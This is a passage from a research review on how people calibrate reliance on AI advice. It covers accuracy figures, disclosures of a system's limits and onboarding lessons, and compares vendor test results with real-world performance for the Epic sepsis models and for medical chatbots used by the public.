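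After feedback, the model's first-half score had the largest effect on the switch fraction. A score of 95% rather than 55% raised it by 0.75 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 for stated accuracy, and confidence had no clear effect. But in the second half, the model was right on 80% of dates in every group, while people's own first guesses were right on 63%. Those who followed the model less because of a poor first half were therefore rejecting advice that was, on average, more accurate than their own guesses.

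This is disappointing, because a score for each case would let a nurse accept some outputs and check others. However, Rechkemmer and Yin compared groups who saw generally high scores with groups who saw generally low ones, which reveals little about whether a person who sees both kinds would use them to choose between cases. For three of their four models, the scores were also only weakly related to whether predictions were right. Rechkemmer and Yin cite earlier research in which people followed more confident predictions more often, and suggest that people may treat an accuracy figure as a fact and a confidence score as an estimate. If so, confidence scores may work better when people aren't also shown an accuracy figure.

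### Explaining the figure

He and colleagues tested another possible reason for the weak effect of accuracy figures, that people don't really understand percentages. They asked 281 people to approve or reject ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. One group saw only the advice, and a second also saw that the system was 75% accurate. A third group saw the advice and the 75% figure, and were also told, as an analogy, that the system was about as reliable as the AstraZeneca Covid vaccine, a five-day weather forecast or the punctuality of French trains.

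Neither the figure nor the analogies changed how often people followed the system. People who knew the subject of their analogy well reported a better understanding of the system, but they didn't rely on it any more appropriately. The analogies may even have made decisions worse. People who saw one made correct decisions 48% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the figure and 54% for people who saw only the system's advice.

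Some participants seem to have judged the system by their opinion of what it was compared to. One distrusted weather forecasts and therefore distrusted the system. But in a follow-up experiment, 248 people each saw all three analogies and relied on the system about equally with each, although they knew far less about French trains than about vaccines or the weather. The researchers think the analogies may instead have reminded people that the system could fail, but not that they could fail too.

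Unlike the speed-dating researchers, He and colleagues also measured whether people relied on the system when it was right. People whose first answer was wrong took the system's correct advice only about 40% of the time. About half of people's mistakes were on cases the system got right, and the other half were on cases it got wrong. The system was right on seven of the ten applications, so always following it would have beaten the participants' average accuracy of 52%.

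He et al. suspect that people overestimated their own ability. This is plausible, since 20 people who did the task without advice in a pilot study were right only 43% of the time, worse than guessing. But the experiment didn't ask participants how well they thought they were doing, so the explanation is untested. It fits the speed-dating results, where people followed the model more after seeing their own scores.

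He and colleagues' result may be consistent with Yin and colleagues' finding that stated accuracy matters. The 75% figure in the loan experiment is close to the 70% figure that, in the speed-dating task, influenced people no more than giving no figure. The loan experiment was also smaller. He and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect an eta squared of about 0.06, but the speed-dating effect on agreement was only 0.036, even with stated accuracies as high as 95%. The loan experiment is therefore decent evidence against a large effect of a 75% figure, but weak evidence against a small one.

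Results from some simulated military tasks were more encouraging. People managing several unmanned aircraft used target-recognition software more appropriately, and performed better, when they knew its overall success rate. An accuracy figure may be especially helpful when operators have to plan how to divide their attention between the tool and other work.

### Whether experience corrects a wrong expectation

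People who start with the wrong idea of a tool's accuracy might still correct it by using the tool. A proper test of this needs a group given an accurate figure as well as groups given misleading ones. None of the speed-dating groups saw a stated accuracy equal to the accuracy they later observed. Barg-Walkow and Rogers included an accurately informed group in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*. They introduced automation that was 75% reliable as 90%, 75% or 60% reliable, and tracked how people's expectations and use of it developed.

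Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, looked at experience without any stated figure. Their participants answered 30 two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. During the first four conversations the assistant argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants then adopted its answer:

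| | Always right before | Right half the time before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, with feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Feedback here meant learning the correct answer after each conversation. People who received it adjusted, but not enough. On a two-choice question, an assistant that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because people can choose the opposite answer. In the first experiment, however, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded 61% of people after four errors in a row.

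Without feedback, the assistant's record had no detectable effect on whether people followed it in the fifth conversation. (The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance.) This held even in the third experiment, where participants had answered the last question correctly and with 95% confidence on average. A general warning evidently wasn't enough to change this, since the instructions in the first two experiments had told people that the adviser might not always be correct. People in the second experiment gave the always-wrong assistant a higher rating for how often it was wrong (4.0 on a seven-point scale, against 3.0 for the always-right one), but followed it just as readily.

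People's trust in the assistant was high from the start and fell when they saw mistakes, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected it to start low and grow as the assistant proved itself. In a fourth experiment, AI assistants persuaded people in 83% of first-conversation disagreements, compared with 50% for human advisers. If operators also start out this trusting, an honest but modest test result would have to lower their expectations, which vendors usually don't want.

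A ward is often closer to the condition without feedback. Suppose a nurse acts on a flag, a doctor treats the patient and the patient stays well. The treatment may have prevented a crisis, or the flag may have been false, and the nurse can't tell which. If she ignores a flag and the patient collapses, she learns that the flag was right, but perhaps hours later and after a change of shift.

Still, the assistants in these experiments were unusual because Jones and colleagues had instructed them to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to make false claims. In one version of the third experiment, people saw only a single line giving the assistant's answer, which is closer to a flag on a screen. Without feedback, these hints persuaded 19% of people if the assistant had always been right and 16% if it had always been wrong. With feedback, the rates were 25% and 6%. The hints were much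 less persuasive than conversation, but people again needed feedback to tell an accurate assistant from an inaccurate one.

None of the groups saw an accuracy figure, so the experiments don't show whether a good testing record could make up for missing feedback. That may be the most useful thing to test next, because deployers can often provide an accuracy figure when they can't provide prompt and reliable feedback on each case.

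### How far the results apply to deployers

A purchasing committee is in roughly the position of the speed-dating participants before feedback, with a figure to read and no outputs of its own. Stated accuracy had the most influence at that stage. However, a committee can discuss the figure, ask for more information and take weeks to decide. It also makes only one decision about whether to buy, so a modest shift in opinion could change the outcome if the members are nearly undecided.

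None of the main experiments tested professionals doing their own jobs. Yin and colleagues and Rechkemmer and Yin recruited workers from Mechanical Turk, while He and colleagues used Prolific, a similar website. Jones and colleagues used psychology students and, in the last experiment, Prolific users. Evidence from professionals is limited. In one experiment, 22 operators of unmanned aircraft worked with a hypothetical target-identification system of high or low reliability, and the difference in reliability affected their trust less than the researchers had intended.

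Professionals could be better or worse than the public at judging when to follow a tool. A specialist who outperforms the tool on some cases has good reason to follow it less, and may recognise its errors without feedback. But she may also be more confident than her record justifies. The public's average of 54% on the first half of Rechkemmer and Yin's speed dates is a poor guide to how a radiologist would weigh her own judgement against a model's.

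The stakes were also low. A wrong prediction in the better-paid half of the first speed-dating experiment cost 10 cents, and Yin and colleagues caution that doctors making life-or-death decisions might behave differently. The speed-dating and loan tasks also treated both kinds of error as equally bad, so they can't show whether people would demand a more accurate tool before leaving a patient until morning than before calling a doctor, as the threshold rule requires.

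Participants also saw only overall accuracy, whereas a good testing record would include sensitivity and specificity. The public does seem to care about the difference between types of error. Yin and colleagues cite a survey by Kay, Patel and Kientz in which people judging four hypothetical applications generally gave more weight to sensitivity than to positive predictive value, by an amount that depended on the application.

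An experiment by Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward, which Yin and colleagues also describe, may most closely resemble a buyer's decision. People chose between pairs of models that predict whether offenders will reoffend. They paid most attention to the size of the training data, the source of the algorithm and the stated accuracy. They less often considered whether the training data were relevant, although a large dataset from the wrong population may be of little use.

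## Experiments that tell people about limits, errors and examples

Besides overall accuracy, a testing record can describe how the developer built the system, show examples of its output or list the kinds of case it gets wrong. In experiments, general information about a system mostly made people follow it more, whether or not it was right. Results were more promising when experimenters told people which cases the system handles badly or let them practise on such cases.

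### General information about a system

Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, gave 175 adults 32 two-choice questions. For half the questions, participants had to tell apart similar animals, such as leopards and jaguars, and for the other half they had to judge which of two photographs showed more people. They had no help on some questions and saw a real model's recommendation on others. Sometimes the recommendation came with four short videos about the model's design, its training data, its accuracy on that kind of question and the numbers behind that recommendation. The videos were either optional or compulsory.

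| | Animals | Crowds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers without a recommendation | 58.7% | 71.9% |
| Change when the recommendation was right | +31.3 points | +18.1 points |
| Change when the recommendation was wrong | −36.1 points | −36.0 points |

Compulsory videos raised agreement with the model by 8 points on crowds and by 3.7 points on animals, though the second increase could be due to chance. The videos did not help people reject wrong recommendations. The accuracy stated in the videos ranged from 72% to 93%, but people trusted the model about equally at both ends of that range.

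Knowledge of mathematics and machine learning helped a little. The 19 people who scored highest on both resisted wrong recommendations better than most other groups. When a video showed that the model's uncertainty was very high, people with more mathematics tended to reject the recommendation more often and people with less tended to accept it more often, but few of these differences were statistically reliable. A hospital that wants knowledgeable readers for a testing record shouldn't just rely on volunteers, because more of the self-described experts came from the group with the lowest machine-learning scores than from either higher-scoring group.

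These results make the participants' choices look worse than they were, because Suresh and colleagues chose the questions so that half the recommendations were wrong, although the models were right at least 72% of the time in tests. Someone who was right on 59% of animal questions unaided and believed the video about accuracy had good reason to follow nearly every recommendation. With a typical mix of questions, following the model more would have raised people's scores. The experiment is better evidence that the videos didn't help people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. People could do this to some extent anyway, rejecting 28.7% of the wrong recommendations and 9.5% of the right ones.

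### Demonstrating a system's limits

A more direct approach is to show people how a system can fail. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) did this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. They preregistered the experiment, publishing their hypotheses and methods in advance, and asked 418 people in the UK, balanced by sex, age and region, to judge 15 predictions about whether a skin lesion was melanoma. Each prediction came with the image, a melanoma score, a score for how closely the image resembled the training data, and a map of the areas that most influenced the model.

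All participants learned the system's overall accuracy beforehand. They also received one of five introductions:

- no examples
- two confident predictions
- two unconfident predictions
- one confident and one unconfident prediction
- one of each, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the output

After each case, people rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, each from 0 to 100. The trust and trustworthiness ratings were so similar that the researchers merged them. They measured calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and six benchmarks of the system's real performance, such as its accuracy on the cases that person had seen.

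Only the introduction with the demonstration differed reliably from the one with no examples, and only on the case-by-case ratings. It affected the calibration of trust on three of the six benchmarks and the calibration of accuracy estimates on four. On a 30-item trust questionnaire, no difference remained after the analysis controlled for prior differences between people, including how readily they trusted AI in general. Seeing confident rather than unconfident examples made no difference.

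The demonstration also didn't make people more wary. Those who saw it rated their trust at 73 out of 100 on average, compared with 67 for those who saw no examples. Perhaps a developer who admits weaknesses seems more honest, but the experiment didn't test this. If the effect is real, a vendor could gain trust by disclosing a limit.

The introductions explained about 3% of the variance in the calibration of case-by-case ratings, while the set of 15 cases a person saw explained 31% for trust and 33% for accuracy estimates. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience with the system mattered more than the introduction. However, part of this gap comes from the way they measured calibration. If everyone rated every prediction at 70, people who saw cases where the system was 70% accurate would be perfectly calibrated, and people who saw cases where it was 50% accurate would be 20 points off.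 The set of cases would then explain all the variance in calibration, even though nobody had learned anything from it. For the trust ratings themselves, the two effects were much closer in size, with the cases explaining 6.4% of the variance and the introductions a further 5.4%.

Calibration did not visibly improve over the 15 cases. This is weak evidence that experience doesn't help, because the researchers' statistical models of calibration over time were too unreliable to report. Participants also never learned which lesions were melanomas, so they couldn't tell which predictions had been wrong. The experiment measured what participants thought of the predictions. They didn't have to make a medical decision, so it doesn't show whether the demonstration would change what anyone does about a suspicious mole.

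### Saying where a system fails

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested a narrower kind of disclosure and did measure decisions. When a particular kind of case came up, they told people how accurate the AI was on cases of that kind. The 225 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, each did one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images or identifying birds. In each task, one group worked alone, another saw the AI's answers, and a third saw the answers with descriptions of its accuracy.

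The researchers scripted the AI's answers. They told people it was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 22 (73%) of the 30 cases each person judged. It got 19 of 20 ordinary cases right and only 3 of 10 cases from two weak spots. In the bird task, for example, it confused two kinds of wren and two kinds of woodpecker. In the review task, it did badly on very short reviews and on reviews with more than three exclamation marks. On the ten weak-spot cases, the third group saw a line such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

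On reviews and birds, people with the AI and the descriptions were more accurate than people working alone (allowing for chance, by 6 to 22 points on reviews and 0 to 16 points on birds). On satellite images there was no difference, since people were already right about 90% of the time. The group with descriptions did not reliably beat the group that saw only the AI's answers in any task. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

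Separate results for the AI's weak spots and for ordinary cases suggest two ways descriptions might help. In the bird task, people could tell the woodpeckers apart on their own, did worse when they saw the AI's answer without a description, and recovered when a description warned them about this weak spot. In the review task, the warnings made no detectable difference to accuracy on the weak spots, and the whole improvement came from ordinary reviews, where people followed the AI more. Cabrera and colleagues think that when an AI's errors fall into known groups, it seems more reliable everywhere else.

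When judging reviews, the group given descriptions of the AI's two weak spots averaged less than the AI's own 73%. Each review had only two possible answers, so someone who reversed the AI's answer in both weak spots and accepted it elsewhere would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people didn't know what to do with the warning because they had no good way of judging the reviews themselves.

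The descriptions did not change how much people said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they would use it again. A deployer who evaluated such warnings with a staff survey might conclude that the warnings had no effect.

### Teaching people when to defer

Operators might make better use of this information if they could practise with it. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) had 150 people answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Participants could hand any question to a simulated AI, which was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. One group first had nine lessons. In each, they answered a question, learned the correct answer and the AI's answer, saw two contrasting examples and wrote a rule for when to use the AI. A comparison group had none.

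The lessons produced no overall gain. Answers were scored from 0 to 100 by how closely they matched the correct ones, and people with lessons averaged 58.2, compared with 57.6 for people without them. Those with lessons did better on the questions they answered themselves (67.6 against 57.6) and worse on those they left to the AI (50.7 against 57.8). But the comparison was uneven, because only the people without lessons could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The lessons may have roughly made up for not seeing the answer first.

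Half of the people who had lessons worked out the right rules, for example that the AI was good at questions about soccer. They scored about 9 points higher than the other half. Either the rules helped or more attentive people did better at both the lessons and the test.

Mozannar and other colleagues then tried real models, in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023). An algorithm searched for groups of cases in which people tended to follow the AI when they shouldn't, or to ignore it when they should follow it. A language model then described each group in words, for instance as uncongested highways at night. In each lesson, people judged a case, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and then read the description, with advice on whether to use the AI for such cases. The main task was to say whether a blurred photograph of a road contained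 a traffic light:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| People alone | 78.5% |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% |
| With practice and feedback, but no descriptions | 80.4% |
| With full lessons | 82.6% |
| With on-screen advice, but no lessons | 81.4% |
| With full lessons and on-screen advice | 79.9% |

Only the full lessons reliably improved accuracy over using the AI without lessons. The researchers take this to mean that the descriptions mattered, not just the practice. That is plausible, but accuracy was only 2.2 points higher with the full lessons than with practice and feedback, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

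In a second task, people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI language model. The lessons had no effect on accuracy (74.4% with them, 75.0% without), and on-screen advice about when to use the AI may have lowered it, to 69.8%. The researchers note that GPT-3.5 was about 20 points more accurate than people working alone, and that its short explanations often indicated when an answer was uncertain. People therefore had less to gain from lessons about when to doubt it.

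Everyone in both tasks, including those without lessons, had also read a short card very similar to a model card. For the road photographs, it gave the average accuracy of the AI (78%) and of people (72%), and the AI's accuracy on several kinds of image. Even with this card and the AI's answers, people did no better than they did alone. Every group had the card, so the experiment can't show what it contributed, but its contents suggest why it might not have helped much. The AI's accuracy was 90% on images with more than five traffic lights, 62% on images with one to four and 86% on images with none, but people who already knew the number of traffic lights wouldn't need the AI. For categories people could recognise without knowing the answer, such as daytime weather or few pedestrians, the AI's accuracy was between 75% and 83%, close to its average.

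Many testing records break results down by something the user can't observe. Sensitivity and specificity, for example, are useful to a buyer, but a nurse doesn't know which one applies to her patient, because that depends on whether the patient has the condition. She needs results broken down by things she can see, such as the patient's age or ward.

### What people infer from a few examples

People also draw conclusions from the outputs they happen to see. A nurse who watches a chatbot answer a hard question about drug interactions may assume that it can also calculate a dose. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this pattern the human generalization function. It maps a question and a language model's answer, right or wrong, to the probability a person then assigns to the model answering another question correctly.

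To measure how seeing one answer changes what people expect of a model, researchers collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks, in subjects ranging from law to moral reasoning. People estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision, so the researchers looked for pairs that would. People's revisions were fairly predictable. BERT, a small language model trained on the judgements, predicted which pairs would lead to a revision with an AUROC of 0.81. It predicted revisions more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

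This matters because people choose what to use a model for. Its accuracy in use is

Σ h(x) × t(x)

where h(x) is the share of its work that consists of question x, and t(x) is 1 if it answers that question correctly and 0 if not. A benchmark fixes h in advance. In use, h depends on what people believe about the model, so a better model can raise t and still do worse overall.

Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models. The narrow model can do only arithmetic. The broad model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. The broad model is therefore at least as good as the narrow one on every question. Suppose a user realises that the narrow model can do only arithmetic and gives it nothing else, so it gets everything right. The same user assumes that the broad model can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question,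 so it gets a third of them wrong.

To see whether anything similar happens with real models, the researchers scored eight of them on how well people's beliefs would match the models' right and wrong answers. They varied how much a wrong answer counted. Each weighting corresponds to an acceptance threshold for using the model:

| | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
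| Alpaca (7B), a small model | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score at 50% and the worst at 99%. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on how doubtful people are about questions the model gets wrong, and people were slightly too confident in GPT-4 on those questions. But the gap between best and worst is only 0.013, and GPT-4 still had the best score at 90%. The results also come from only 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the beliefs were BERT's estimates of what people would think. The argument that a better model can do worse in use is sound, but these results are weak evidence that GPT-4 did.

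GPT-4 dates from 2023, and it is unknown whether the reversal would appear with current models. Later experiments found related mistakes. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people's predictions of choices made by GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, were closer to human choices than to the model's. The same paper describes work by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people assumed that questions hard for humans would also be hard for a language model. Contrary evidence may not correct such assumptions. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing that they weren't.

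A model's own explanations may not help much either. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Reading its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

A sales demonstration is therefore a risky basis for a purchase, even if the vendor hasn't rigged it, because a committee that sees a few impressive answers may assume the system can be trusted with easier tasks. Statistical forecasts may eventually do better than intuition. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes research in *Nature* that uses an "ability profile" of a model to predict its performance on unfamiliar tasks.

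### What set the useful disclosures apart

The disclosures that seem to have improved decisions gave people a reason to treat some cases differently from others. For example, a person warned about woodpeckers can see when one is on the screen and apply the warning then. Most of the videos in Suresh and colleagues' experiment described the model in general or its accuracy on a whole category of questions. Such information can change how often someone follows the model, but it can't help them choose when to follow it. The videos about individual recommendations could have helped with that choice, and those were the ones that seemed to benefit people with more background in mathematics.

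People also needed a better alternative to following the AI. The bird-watchers could identify a woodpecker themselves once they stopped deferring to it, but the people judging reviews had little other basis for their decisions. Similarly, a warning on a hospital's tool may help a nurse who can examine the patient but be useless to one who can't, so the warning should probably include an instruction, such as to call a doctor.

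Practice with feedback may also matter, but lessons that included it improved results only on the traffic-light task, not on multiple-choice questions. The lessons combined practice, feedback and descriptions of weak spots, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The evidence for on-screen information is also mixed, since it seemed to help on the bird task but may have hurt on multiple-choice questions.

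These comparisons are between experiments that used different tasks, AIs and participants, and nearly all the participants were members of the public. A more decisive experiment would present the same list of a system's weak spots to some operators as a document, to others as warnings on the relevant cases, and to others as lessons. If the document worked as well as the lessons, a hospital could avoid paying for training.

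## Studies that compare test results with performance in use

A deployer that reads a test result correctly will still trust a system too much or too little if the system performs differently in use. Some researchers have measured the same system in a test and in use, or in conditions close to use, which gives deployers an idea of how much to adjust for the difference. The gap in performance ranges from almost nothing for some hospital models to about 60 percentage points for members of the public using medical chatbots. Its size depends largely on what changed after the test, which may be the patients, the users, the task or the system's own behaviour.

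### Different patients: the Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells patient-record software to many American hospitals, along with models that make predictions from those records. In 2018 it released a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026).

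In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of the patients' 38,455 hospital stays. The model's AUROC was only 0.63. With alerts set to go off at a score of 6, it flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 (67%) of the sepsis cases. It caught the other 843, so about one flag in eight was correct.

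Doctors would have learned nothing new from many of those 843 flags, because the patients were already getting timely antibiotics. Only 183 flags were for patients with sepsis who did not get timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to review about 38 flagged stays for each patient whose treatment the model might have sped up.

The two tests measured different things, so differences between Michigan's patients and Epic's may not explain the whole shortfall. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful, and the two sides also disagreed about when sepsis begins. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection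 already, so a model that uses those orders can score well without giving the doctor any warning.

Comparing hospitals within a single study gives better evidence of how differences between patients affect the model's performance. Patel and colleagues list results from nine hospitals that Lyons and colleagues studied in 2023, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72. Sepsis rates were about 12% at the two hospitals with the lowest AUROCs and 4% to 5% at the two with the highest. Assuming the researchers defined sepsis the same way at every hospital, moving the model from one to another could change its AUROC by as much as 0.18, which is about the gap between Michigan's result and the top of Epic's range.

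Some hospitals did see the performance Epic reported. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across external studies, from slightly worse than chance to the top of Epic's reported range. A purchasing committee with only Epic's figure could not have known where its own hospital would fall between 0.47 and 0.83.

### The second version

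Epic released a new version in 2022. Hospitals can fine-tune it, which means adjusting the model with data on their own past patients. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, then measured its performance in real use, over 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. To compare sites, they set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

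| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Sepsis rate among visits analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

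Epic's figure held up well. Two sites scored above its range, one scored within it, and Michigan scored 0.01 below it. The old model, running silently on the same patients, had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84.

However, a hospital that knew the AUROC in advance would have been unprepared for much of this. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught well under 60% of its cases. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but more false alarms per genuine flag than Oregon, because sepsis is rarer at MetroHealth. At every site, staff would have to handle or find a way to silence at least 21 alerts for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours.

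The last row of the table also matters because the results leave out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases (60% of the remaining 70%).

Two caveats apply to the good AUROC. All four health systems had fine-tuned the model first, so the result doesn't show how it performs without fine-tuning. Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends at least 35,000 past visits for fine-tuning, which a small rural hospital might take years to accumulate. The alerts were also live during the study. An alert may prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate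 than it was. This effect was probably small, since sepsis rates didn't change noticeably when the health systems introduced the new model, and the old one had already been sending alerts.

Epic says that in August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with a total of 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. The newer study gives those still using the first version no reason to trust it more.

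### When the vendor's figure holds

The first sepsis model has become the standard example of a misleading vendor figure. Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026), in *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, use it to argue that evaluation should start locally. But it was one of the worst cases among Epic's models, as Patel and colleagues found when they pooled the external studies:

| Model predicts | AUROC from Epic | AUROC from external studies |
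|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Death within a year | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 |

For the last two, Epic's figure was almost exactly right, although the intensive care result comes from a single external study. No external average was higher than Epic's figure, so the errors favour the vendor. Patel and colleagues suspect that hospitals with poor results are less likely to publish them, so the table may understate how much the errors favour the vendor.

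However, some of the gaps are probably larger than a typical hospital would see. Two of the three external studies of the model that predicts death within a year looked only at cancer patients, and found AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71. The third covered 215,731 older adults and found 0.82. Cancer patients, particularly those whose disease has spread, are nearly all at fairly high risk, so ranking them is harder than telling sick people from healthy ones. For a hospital using the model on older patients in general, 0.07 would be a better guess at the drop in AUROC than 0.13.

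An average can also be accurate when results differ widely between sites. The ward deterioration model's external average was within 0.01 of Epic's figure, but individual results ranged from 0.63, for 500 Covid patients, to 0.85. In one study of seven hospitals, they ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. A hospital that relied on the average could be off by about 0.08 in an ordinary case, so deployers have to allow for the spread between sites as well as the average shortfall.

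Several machine-learning researchers have plotted many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data and found that, on suitably scaled axes, the points fell close to a straight line. A deployer could use such a line to predict how well a model would do in a new setting, and the best model in the test would remain the best in use. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, also found a relationship, but a curved one. They trained 500 models on each of several sets of images in which 90% of the examples came from one group and 10% from another, then tested them on an even mix. An existing method that assumes a straight line consistently overestimated accuracy when the training images contained misleading shortcuts. For example, if most of the cats are indoors, a model may learn to recognise living rooms instead of cats.

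The arithmetic behind this is useful to a deployer even without the curve. Suppose a model is 95% accurate on the larger group and 65% on the smaller:

- accuracy in the test = 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 65% = 92%
- accuracy on an even mix = 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 65% = 80%

A hospital can calculate the second figure from its own mix of patients if the record gives results for each group and accuracy within each group stays the same. If the record gives only the 92%, accuracy on an even mix could be anywhere from 60% to about 96%, because the smaller group has little effect on the overall score.

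Corso and colleagues found little such connection, so test scores seem to predict performance in use well for some kinds of shift and badly for others. A deployer usually can't tell in advance which kind it faces. The alternative is to evaluate the model locally, but Bielick and colleagues report that about two in five American hospitals that use predictive models don't do this. Local results also go out of date. Bielick and colleagues describe a study that followed four models over 2.5 years and 1.83 million records, in which performance declined gradually as the patients changed, most noticeably at one year.

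### Different users: the public and medical chatbots

A chatbot's answer depends on what the user types, unlike the sepsis model's score, which is calculated in the same way whoever is on shift. A test in which researchers write the questions may therefore be a poor guide to what ordinary people will get from the chatbot. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured the difference between test results and results with ordinary users in a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in the UK.

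Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache. Participants chose one of five actions, ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they had in mind. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

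On their own, the models identified at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at identifying conditions.

The conversations reveal where the information got lost:

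| Named at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, at some point in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first drop, of about 26 points on average, came mainly from what people told the models. Bean and colleagues examined 30 conversations, and in 16 of them the first message left out important details. Sometimes the problem was the model's response. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

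The second drop was larger, at 34 points or more, and it happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. People listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. This resembles the discrimination loss described earlier, which comes from following a system in the wrong cases.

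The gap of at least 12 points in choosing what to do is probably more important than the gap of 60 points in naming conditions, because people can still go to hospital when they need to, even if they have the wrong diagnosis in mind. The measure for naming conditions also counts an answer as correct if it includes any relevant condition, which favours long lists, and the participants' lists were short. For Llama 3, the difference in choosing an action was small enough to be due to chance.

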